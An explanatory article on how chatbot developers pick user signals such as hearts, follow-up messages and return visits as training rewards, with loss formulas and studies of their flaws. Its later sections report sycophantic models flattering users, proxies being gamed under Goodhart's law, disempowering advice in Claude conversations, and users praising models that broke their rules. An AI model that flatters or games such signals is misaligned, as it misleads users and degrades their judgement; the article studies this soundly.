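# Choosing a user signal for preference training: availability at scale versus correlation with long-term satisfaction

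## User signals and how a model is trained on them

A company that runs a chatbot can train the chatbot's language model on what people do in the product. People react to a response with a thumb or an emoji, reply to it, rewrite their question, come back the next day or stay away. Any such act that a developer can read as a judgement of a response is a user signal. The developer usually wants people to be satisfied with the product months later, or at least still using it. Nobody can observe this long-term outcome in time to train next month's model, so the developer picks a user signal as a proxy, a measure that is available soon and stands in for the long-term outcome.

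Choosing a signal is difficult because the plentiful ones are mostly not the ones that best indicate whether a user was satisfied. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes the heart reaction in Meta's AI assistant, which a user leaves by holding a finger on a message and picking a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but a user who takes the trouble to leave one was probably pleased with something. A much more plentiful signal is whether the user sends another message, which *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), an account of Meta's character chatbots, counts as present if the user continues within ten minutes. This gives a yes or no for every response the model writes, but users may continue either because an answer delighted them or because it missed the point and they have to ask again.

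### Training on paid comparisons

Developers paid for the human judgements they first used to train chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known published method, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from the model. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one.

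The next step is to train a reward model, a model that predicts the contractors' judgements. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, the score of a response to a given prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the training loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another is its share of their combined strength. If strength is the exponential of a score *r*, the chance of a judge preferring response *y_c* to response *y_r* for the prompt *x* depends only on the gap between their scores:

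$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response at 2 and the rejected one at 1. The formula then gives the human's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, and training raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss. This property becomes important when the training data no longer comes in pairs.

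In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models trained on contractors' choices predicted the same contractors' choices about 72% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

Last, the developer trains the chatbot itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier. There is usually no further conversation in this loop: one prompt, one response, one score. The full objective, as Lambert writes it, subtracts a penalty:

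$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. If π gives a response ten times the probability that π_ref gave it, the penalty for that response is β ln 10, or about 2.3β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further would raise the score.

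The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model because the reward model was trained on only a certain range of responses, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. The penalty does not ensure that the changes are improvements. If the reward model is wrong about something common, the policy can learn the error while staying close to the starting model.

Leading developers now use longer training recipes than this. Lambert describes many rounds of training, automatic rewards for mathematics and code that a program can check, and specialist models that developers merge into one at the end. Several of these recipes still include reward models trained on preferences, for the qualities that no program can check.

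### Why developers turn to users

Paid comparisons are expensive, and a developer has to keep buying new ones because the most useful comparisons are between responses from the model in training or a closely related model. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at around $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. User signals cost almost nothing to collect, and because they come from the deployed product, they always concern a recent model.

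Annotators' judgements may also differ from those of users. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors had not written the prompts and had to infer from the text alone what the writer wanted. Han and colleagues go further, arguing that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, so training on their choices yields the researchers' idea of a good answer, while everyday users may have other priorities.

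Annotation guidelines are also a safeguard against harmful output. OpenAI picked its contractors partly for their ability to spot such output, but users who tap a heart button haven't been asked to look for it. Han and colleagues found that users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a correct one. A developer who moves from annotators to users therefore replaces the annotators' bias with the users' bias against refusals.

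Search engines and recommender systems learned long ago to rank results largely from clicks. Chatbots have had less user feedback to learn from. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a conversation has hardly anything to click on, and only 1–3% of users ever press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### From pairs to single marks

A few product features yield preference pairs. ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses side by side and asked which they prefer, and the Bradley-Terry loss can be applied directly to this data. Most user signals don't come in pairs. A heart, for example, applies to a single response, and the user never saw an alternative.

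The reward model therefore becomes a classifier. It reads the conversation so far and the response, and outputs a probability *p* that the signal will occur. Write *s* = 1 if the signal did occur and *s* = 0 if it did not. The loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

If the classifier gives a heart a probability of 20% and the heart comes, the loss is 1.61; if no heart comes, it is 0.22. Both Meta teams train their signal models this way. With a rare signal there is an immediate snag, since a classifier that always predicts "no heart" is right 999 times in 1,000. Han and colleagues dealt with this by enriching the data until hearts made up a tenth of it. (Other methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy on single good-or-bad labels.)

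Without pairs, it is harder to assign credit, meaning to work out what earned the mark. In a comparison, both responses answer the same prompt, follow the same history and are judged by the same person. Whatever they share adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, like the 100 points above. Nothing cancels in the cross-entropy loss. The classifier has to distinguish a conversation that received a heart from an unrelated one that did not, and the response is only one possible reason for the difference. The user may give hearts often, the topic may be cheerful, or an answer three turns earlier may have been excellent.

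Nie and colleagues found several problems of this kind. The ratio of positive to negative marks differed widely between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could predict well by recognising the type and ignoring the quality of the answer. Their models also relied too much on the mood of earlier turns. Users tended to give the thumbs-up to a concrete answer and not to the clarifying question that came before it. A classifier trained on such data learns to score long answers above clarifying questions, including the questions that made the good answers possible.

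The classifier's bonus for cheerful topics cancels during policy training, because the competing responses all answer the same prompt. A bonus for response features that go along with those topics does not cancel. If endearments are common in the conversations that draw hearts, for example, the classifier may well score responses higher for containing them, and the policy can add endearments to its response to any prompt.

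Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by training on single labelled responses instead of pairs. From each pair in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, they kept one response at random and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in held-out pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the intact data. The gap narrowed with more data and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

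This is good evidence that changing the loss function does little harm, but weaker evidence about real user signals. The experiment kept one response from each pair at random, so the labels were unrelated to the prompts and the model could not learn the shortcuts that troubled Nie and colleagues. Every response also had a label, from annotators who had seen both options.

In real products most responses get no mark at all, and the classifier counts each of those as a zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, show what is wrong with that. They write the observed signal as a product:

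$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

*Y\** is 1 if the user liked the response, and *T* is 1 if the user is inclined to mark a response they like. A mark appears only when both are 1. In an invented case, users like 70% of responses and one in 700 satisfied users leaves a heart, which gives the familiar rate of one heart per thousand messages. Users still like 69.97% of the responses without a heart, so a missing heart is almost no evidence about whether the user liked the response.

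The classifier therefore learns the chance that a response both pleases the user and prompts a reaction, and users' willingness to react varies with the situation. Wang and colleagues note that people copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a line from a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. To correct for this, they train two estimators together, one for liking and one for willingness to act, and divide each response that drew no reaction among the possible explanations in proportion to their estimated probabilities. They prove that this recovers the right training objective on average if the estimated probabilities are correct. That is a demanding condition, because a product log records only *Y*. Their experiments use datasets with known ratings and simulate users' reluctance to act, so it remains unclear how well the method separates liking from willingness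 to act in a live product.

### What makes a good signal, and what to do with it

Han and colleagues give three criteria for a user signal. It should be available at scale, so that data volume doesn't limit training. It should correlate with long-term satisfaction, which they assess with measures such as retention (whether a user is still active after a set period). Its sentiment should also be unambiguous, so that a developer can tell approval from disapproval. They admit that in practice developers often start with "vibes" and check their choice later, when they have a trained model to examine.

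Few signals do well on all of these criteria. Whether a user continues the conversation can be observed for every response, but it is very ambiguous. Whether they return the next day is close to the long-term outcome, but it can't be attributed to a particular response, so the credit problem is most severe here. The heart is fairly clear but very rare. Availability also depends as much on the size of the product as on the habits of its users. The heart classifier learned from 100,000 conversations with hearts, and at one heart per thousand messages, it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many. Meta can wait for that much data, but a small company probably can't.

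How good a signal has to be also depends on how it is used. The most demanding use is as a training reward, where the classifier's score is part of the policy's objective, usually alongside other rewards for helpfulness and safety. Training then pushes the policy towards anything that raises the score, including outputs that the classifier mistakenly scores too high. This is the usual setting for Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target.

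A developer can instead use the signal to filter training data. In rejection sampling, a model writes several candidate responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if it clears a threshold. The policy then learns to imitate the set. Nie and colleagues used their predictions of "continues" and "thumbs-up" only for this filtering, alongside scores from a preference model trained on annotators' choices, and judged them unsuitable as direct rewards. Filtering puts less pressure on the policy than a direct reward does because it can only select responses that some model already writes. But the team rebuilt the set with every new version of the model, so a small bias can still accumulate.

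The least intrusive way to use a user signal is to test models before release. The developer runs each candidate model on a fixed set of prompts, averages the signal that a classifier predicts for the responses, and holds back any candidate whose average falls. Han and colleagues used 10,000 prompts for this. The classifier can be wrong about many individual responses and still rank models correctly, as long as its errors do not all favour the same model. A bad signal can lead to a bad release decision, but it does not otherwise change the model's behaviour. However, a team that rejects enough candidates on one score is still optimising for that score, though more slowly than if it trained on it.

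## Deciding what long-term satisfaction means

Han and colleagues want a signal that correlates with long-term satisfaction. To measure that correlation, the developer first has to define long-term satisfaction as an outcome that the company could in principle measure, and that choice changes which signals look good. Suppose a chatbot assures a user that she was right in a quarrel with her sister. She gives the answer a thumbs-up and comes back the next day for more advice. A month later the sisters no longer speak, and she regrets it. Her thumbs-up was a good predictor of retention but a bad predictor of her later judgement.

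Developers have six main outcomes to choose from:

| Outcome | What it captures | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How much of people's attention the product takes | At once | It rises when people are absorbed and also when they are stuck |
| Retention | Whether people keep choosing the product | Weeks to months, sometimes years | Habit and dependence also bring people back, and some satisfied people have no further need |
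| Task success | Whether people did what they came to do | Within minutes for code that runs, much later or never for most advice | Many conversations have no task, and a completed task may have been a bad idea |
| Judgement after the advice has played out | Whether the advice held up | Days to months | Few people report back, luck affects results, and people who never discover an error still approve |
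| Survey about the product as a whole | People's general opinion of it | On request, but opinions shift slowly | One change to the product hardly moves it |
| Well-being | How people's lives are going | Months to years | It depends mostly on other things |

### Time spent and return visits

Time spent is the easiest of these to measure, but also the easiest to misread. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with specialists from 15 online platforms, describes an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that judged by activity alone could have mistaken the early result for an improvement.

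Retention would have revealed the Bing problem, though slowly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform", and this is the best argument for it. People click without much thought, but they have to decide to open an app again next week, usually when they have alternatives. Clickbait can therefore raise clicks for a while without keeping people. The paper cites a Facebook experiment that removed some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

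Two years is a long time to wait to evaluate a model that the company will replace within months. Most online experiments last two weeks or less. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to a social media feed takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, just over a quarter of it appears within two weeks.

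Even a developer who could wait to see whether users return would be measuring retention, not satisfaction. People return to a chatbot because their employer pays for it, because their old conversations are there, or out of habit. Someone whose legal dispute ended well thanks to the chatbot's advice may have no reason to come back for a year.

### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make a deeper objection to inferring preferences from behaviour. They compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl. In their model, the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so greed doesn't cause the problem.

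Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at a platform's items one after another, with an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". System 1 reacts only to the current item. With probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, the item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. They treat system 2's interests as the user's real interests.

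System 2 gets an average value of *v̄* from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest survives with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. A visit therefore has two phases. During the first, which lasts 1/(1−*q*) items on average, each item brings a net gain of *v̄* − *W*. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 holds the user for another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and these bring no value and still cost *W* each. The expected length of a visit, *T*, and the user's expected welfare from it, *S*, are:

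$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Users also rely on System 2 to decide whether to open the app at all. They anticipate how visits tend to go, and stay away if the expected welfare is negative.

Take *q* = 0.8, *v̄* = 1.6 and *W* = 1, and let the platform make its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
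|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

From the first row to the second, use rises by 20% and welfare falls by a third. A team that tracks only the length of visits sees steady improvement up to eight items, and then the user goes "cold turkey" and stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises use always leaves the user with zero welfare. If moreish content is also somewhat more valuable to system 2, use and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge.

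The platform could also have reached six items per visit by holding system 2's interest for longer. With *q* = 5/6 and no moreishness, the average visit is six items long, but welfare is 3.6 instead of 2. The platform cannot tell from the average visit length which of the two it has done.

In this model, retention is a better signal than time spent, because system 2 always decides whether to open the app. But that decision is only yes or no, so a user whose welfare is barely above zero comes back as reliably as one whose welfare is 3. Retention therefore doesn't reveal a decline in welfare until the user has left.

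Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research lab, call this all-or-nothing picture unsatisfactory and let the rate of return vary with experience. In their model each past visit, at time *t′*, adds two pulls to the rate at which the user comes back at time *t*:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\Big[\alpha^{1}_{t'}\beta^{1}e^{-\beta^{1}(t-t')} + \alpha^{2}_{t'}\beta^{2}e^{-\beta^{2}(t-t')}\Big], \qquad \beta^{2} < \beta^{1}$$

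Here μ is the user's base rate of visits. The α terms depend on how moreish and how useful the visit was, and the β terms set how fast each pull fades. The impulsive pull, marked 1, fades faster than the pull of usefulness, marked 2. For example, with decay rates of 1 and 0.05 per day, the impulsive pull falls to less than a millionth of its initial strength in two weeks, while the pull of usefulness keeps about half. Someone who returns after a long gap therefore probably does so because earlier visits were worth it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, records of visits are enough to separate the two pulls.

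However, they assume that impulse fades faster, and their experiments use only synthetic data. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of their experience. So the defence of retention holds for passing impulses but not for dependence, which may be the more serious problem for a chatbot.

### When people approve of what doesn't help them

The automatic scrolling in Kleinberg and colleagues' model fits chat less well than it fits a feed, because a chatbot user has to write the next message. In chat, the more important impulse may be the wish to hear that one is right. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

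Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of sycophantic AI in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of these, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined being the narrator of a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the narrator's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model at the system level to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

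After these live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The imagined disputes produced bigger shifts, of 43–62% and 21–28% respectively. Yet people in the live experiment rated the agreeable model's answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its moral character 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

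The last figure is a reason to doubt that retention will correct the faults of ratings, since sycophancy raised both approval and the wish to return. But it measures intention at the end of one session, and Cheng and colleagues did not track whether people came back.

The live experiment also gives weaker evidence than it seems to that the agreeable model served people worse. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, and the other model criticized everyone, so it must have criticized some people unfairly. There was no neutral model for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. But verdicts were assigned at random, so they carried no information about the merits of each case, and people still preferred the flattering one. This shows that ratings can rise without any improvement in the advice.

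*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, looked for related problems in real use. Language models screened and graded 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. The paper calls these forms of "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom reveals whether harm followed.

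Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and fewer than 1% on software development. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%.

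To study users' ratings, the team graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs that harm had already happened, users who had taken up a false belief still rated the conversation above average, but those who had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that was not their own rated it well below average.

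These results are correlations. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious answers. The low ratings also partly reflect how harm was defined, since the graders treated expressions of regret as a sign of it. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative because they point to a limit on asking users later. Most of these people still held the belief and expressed no regret, so they would have given another favourable answer to a follow-up question.

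Task success is a flawed measure for a different reason, since Claude can complete a task and the user can still regret the result. Some users asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives, sent them as written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Retention can be highest among the users who depend on Claude most. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude before almost every action, even asking whether to shower or eat first.

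Users tended to prefer risky answers, but Anthropic's existing preference model, its reward model for helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the same tendency. When the team used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses to each of 360 synthetic prompts that invited disempowering responses, the share of disempowering responses did not change much. On this one problem, raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably make a worse training target than the existing model.

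### Asking people directly

A developer who distrusts both ratings and return visits could ask people every few months how satisfied they are with the product, or with their lives. Social media companies have tried this, and the answers hardly change when the product does. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, report general agreement that most changes to a feed affect product satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect reliably. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, a far bigger change than most, and the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

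Well-being is even harder to shift. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the same overhaul and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new feed and those who had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual two-group formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. If one user in fifty answers the survey, detecting the smaller effect requires nearly eight million users per group.

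A product may do harm even if such a survey shows no effect. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a change of 10% for a tenth of the users, and the risks that Sharma and colleagues found were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation. The survey evidence also comes from feeds, and a new chatbot model may well change people's experience more than a new ranking formula does, though routine updates probably don't.

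Narrower questions work better. One platform at the workshop had reduced unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found general well-being very hard to increase. Another recommended surveys about a single session, which are broader than questions about one post but narrower than questions about the whole product. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to ask a sample of users, a few weeks after a conversation about their health or a relationship, whether the advice had turned out well. This would yield too few answers to compare every new model, but enough to show whether thumbs ratings and return visits agree with users' later judgement on the topics where disagreement is most likely. Retention can then be the routine outcome measure, because it exists for every user and responds to changes in the product, and the follow-up answers can be used to check it.

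### What OpenAI says it wants from ChatGPT

OpenAI has publicly adopted two of these outcomes. In its August 2025 blog post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. OpenAI published the post a few months after withdrawing an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o, and promised in it to better measure usefulness over the long term.

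OpenAI does not explain there how it measures whether people did what they came for, or what it does when the two outcomes conflict. It does make an exception for personal dilemmas. If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, OpenAI says ChatGPT should help them think the question through rather than give an answer. That conversation fails a literal test of task success, because the person came for an answer and didn't get one.

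Later statements from OpenAI emphasize different goals. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo writes for the company that ChatGPT should be the app that delivers the most value, not necessarily the one where people spend the most time. She also wants everyone to have a chat model "they love to talk to", and Cheng and colleagues' participants showed how easily flattery can win that kind of affection. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says that use becomes deeper and more persistent as its systems move "from novelty to habit", and that this predictability strengthens the company's finances. Subscriptions and advertising can earn money from habitual users whether or not those users are better off, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to treat return visits as evidence that users benefit.

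## The candidate signals: how common each is and what it measures

Signals inside a conversation are far more plentiful than return visits and easier to trace to one response. Many of the published counts come from two sets of logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant. Companies seldom publish rates for the signals marked with a dash in the table.

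| Signal | How common | Delay | Who leaves it | What else causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another message | Follows about 61% of responses in WildChat | Seconds to minutes | Anyone who stays | The answer failed, or the user has an unrelated question |
| Correction, complaint or refined request | 26.5% of user messages in WildChat | One message | People who think another try is worthwhile | The first request was vague, or the user had a new idea |
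| Same request again, or "regenerate" | 4.8% of user messages in WildChat (typed repeats only) | One message | People who expect a better second attempt | Curiosity about alternatives, or a technical fault |
| Thanks or praise | 1.25% of user messages in WildChat | One message | Polite people, and people coaxing the model | Courtesy |
| Copying | – | Seconds to minutes | People who need the text elsewhere | The type of task |
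| Accepting or keeping code | One verdict per suggestion | Seconds for acceptance, longer for survival | Programmers | Haste, or a later change of plan |
| Thumb or emoji | Hearts on about 0.1% of messages at Meta; 65 dislikes in 40,000 Chinese sessions | Seconds | A small minority | Flattery, mood, annoyance at a refusal |
| Written comment | – | Minutes | People with strong feelings and time to spare | Faults elsewhere in the product |
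| Survey about one answer | As often as the developer asks, minus people who ignore it | Seconds, or weeks if the developer waits | A random sample, minus the same people | The wording of the question |
| Return visit | One yes or no per user per day | A day or more | Everyone | Habit, need, an employer's subscription |

In WildChat, about 61% of responses get a reply from the user. Conversations average 2.54 turns, and every response except the last gets a reply, so an average of 1.54 out of 2.54 responses do.

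### Continuing the conversation

Whether the user sends another message is the most plentiful signal, but in a general assistant it may indicate dissatisfaction. Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages tried the same request again and gave some indication of what had been missing. Hard requests also take more turns, so this doesn't prove that long conversations serve people badly. But a developer who rewarded longer conversations on such data would mostly reward answers that needed correction. In a character chatbot, where the conversation is the point, continuing is better evidence of enjoyment.

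Silence is just as hard to interpret unless the developer looks at what came before it. A user who gets a train time and leaves is probably content. But in a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem. Timing also helps a little. The same team flagged users who sent their next message within 30 seconds and too soon to have read the answer properly, but found only 756 cases in the 40,000 sessions.

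### Reading the next message

The content of the next message removes some of the ambiguity. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), an early attempt to collect users' reactions from such messages, draws on 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chats with 25 models. About a third of those that were in English and not offensive contained a reaction to the model's answer. Of the 101 reactions, 37 repeated or rephrased the request and only 9 expressed approval. This imbalance makes sense because a user may get a better answer by correcting the model, but not by thanking it.

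The team then had a language model search the whole collection, which produced about 174,000 examples, with 15 negative ones for every positive one. On the conversations that a person had read, only 43% of the passages the model flagged were real reactions, and it missed 42% of the real ones. The team fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on about 8,400 answers that had apparently drawn approval, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model 78% of the time. A version fine-tuned on randomly chosen chats won 75% of the time, so most of the improvement came from training on any chats, and selecting the praised answers added about three points.

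Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were more doubtful about praise. They studied the same LMSYS collection, whose users come to test models, and WildChat, whose users mostly come with their own tasks. In WildChat, praise tended to follow well-written requests. In LMSYS, much of it came from users who were trying to make a model break its rules and praised it when it complied. Praise such as "great answer" can therefore mark a good training example in one product and a harmful one in another.

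Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had objected to an answer and had GPT-4o-mini write a new one, either from the original request alone or with the objection in view. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen conversations. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions, and WildBench of longer, more detailed requests from real users. These are the scores with WildChat as the source:

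| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Objection hidden from the writer | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Objection shown to the writer | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the objection helped on the short questions but hurt on the detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague requests but does harm when the user has already said what they want.

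*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a reply from the earlier team, puts much of the blame on automatic judges. The team had models revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's objection. With the objection, the share of revisions that fixed the problem rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The team then took the cases where only the revision made with the objection fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the one with the fix only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3-8B's. A developer who relies on such a judge could conclude that feedback is useless when it has worked.

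The size of this effect in real conversations is uncertain, because the researchers used another automatic check to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on the real data it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On 2,000 answers in which the researchers had planted an error, the check was much more reliable (a kappa of 0.81), and the judge chose the corrected answer more often, 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. So judges miss corrections, but probably less often than they appeared to in the real conversations.

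The same paper contains another possible reason for the WildBench losses. A model classified only 47.9% of the objections as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is expressing a personal preference. A general model that learned to make all its pasta recipes vegan would serve most people worse.

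Jin and colleagues try to handle personal objections by linking them to the user who made them. Llama-3.1-8B summarises each user's preferences from past conversations, then uses the user's follow-up to rewrite its own unsatisfactory answer. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, which avoids the credit problem of single marks. The team trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

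OpenAI's o3, standing in for the user, preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. A control model trained on rewrites made without the users' follow-ups reached 46.3%, so the follow-ups account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. The method also depends on an existing reward model to filter out poor rewrites, without which the gain shrank to 2.5 points. Jin and colleagues' tests on mathematics and science are weaker evidence about real users because simulated users supplied the feedback.

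Later projects are stricter about what they count. *WildReward* (2026) describes a set of about 186,000 labelled replies. The set excludes unclear replies, counts a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, and corrects for users who object to a proper refusal. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a language model labels programmers' replies to a coding assistant one round at a time, marking them neutral when in doubt. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. A user can test a script by running it, but may thank the chatbot for a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together. The paper also notes that courtesy affects what people write more than what they do. A polite user may thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing.

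### Regenerating, copying and other deliberate actions

Repeating or rephrasing a request is one of the most common signs of a problem with a response. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated and 4,773 rephrased requests in 40,000 sessions, or about 230 for every press of the dislike button. How reliable this signal is depends on the task. A person who asks for the capital of Australia twice probably distrusts the first answer, but a person who asks for a second poem may have liked the first. The "regenerate" button has the same weakness, though it gives the developer two answers to the same request from the same user.

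A user who copies a paragraph into a report has found a use for it, but the absence of copying is weak evidence that an answer failed, for the reasons Wang and colleagues give. Sharing is a less clear signal even when it happens, because people also share answers to complain about them.

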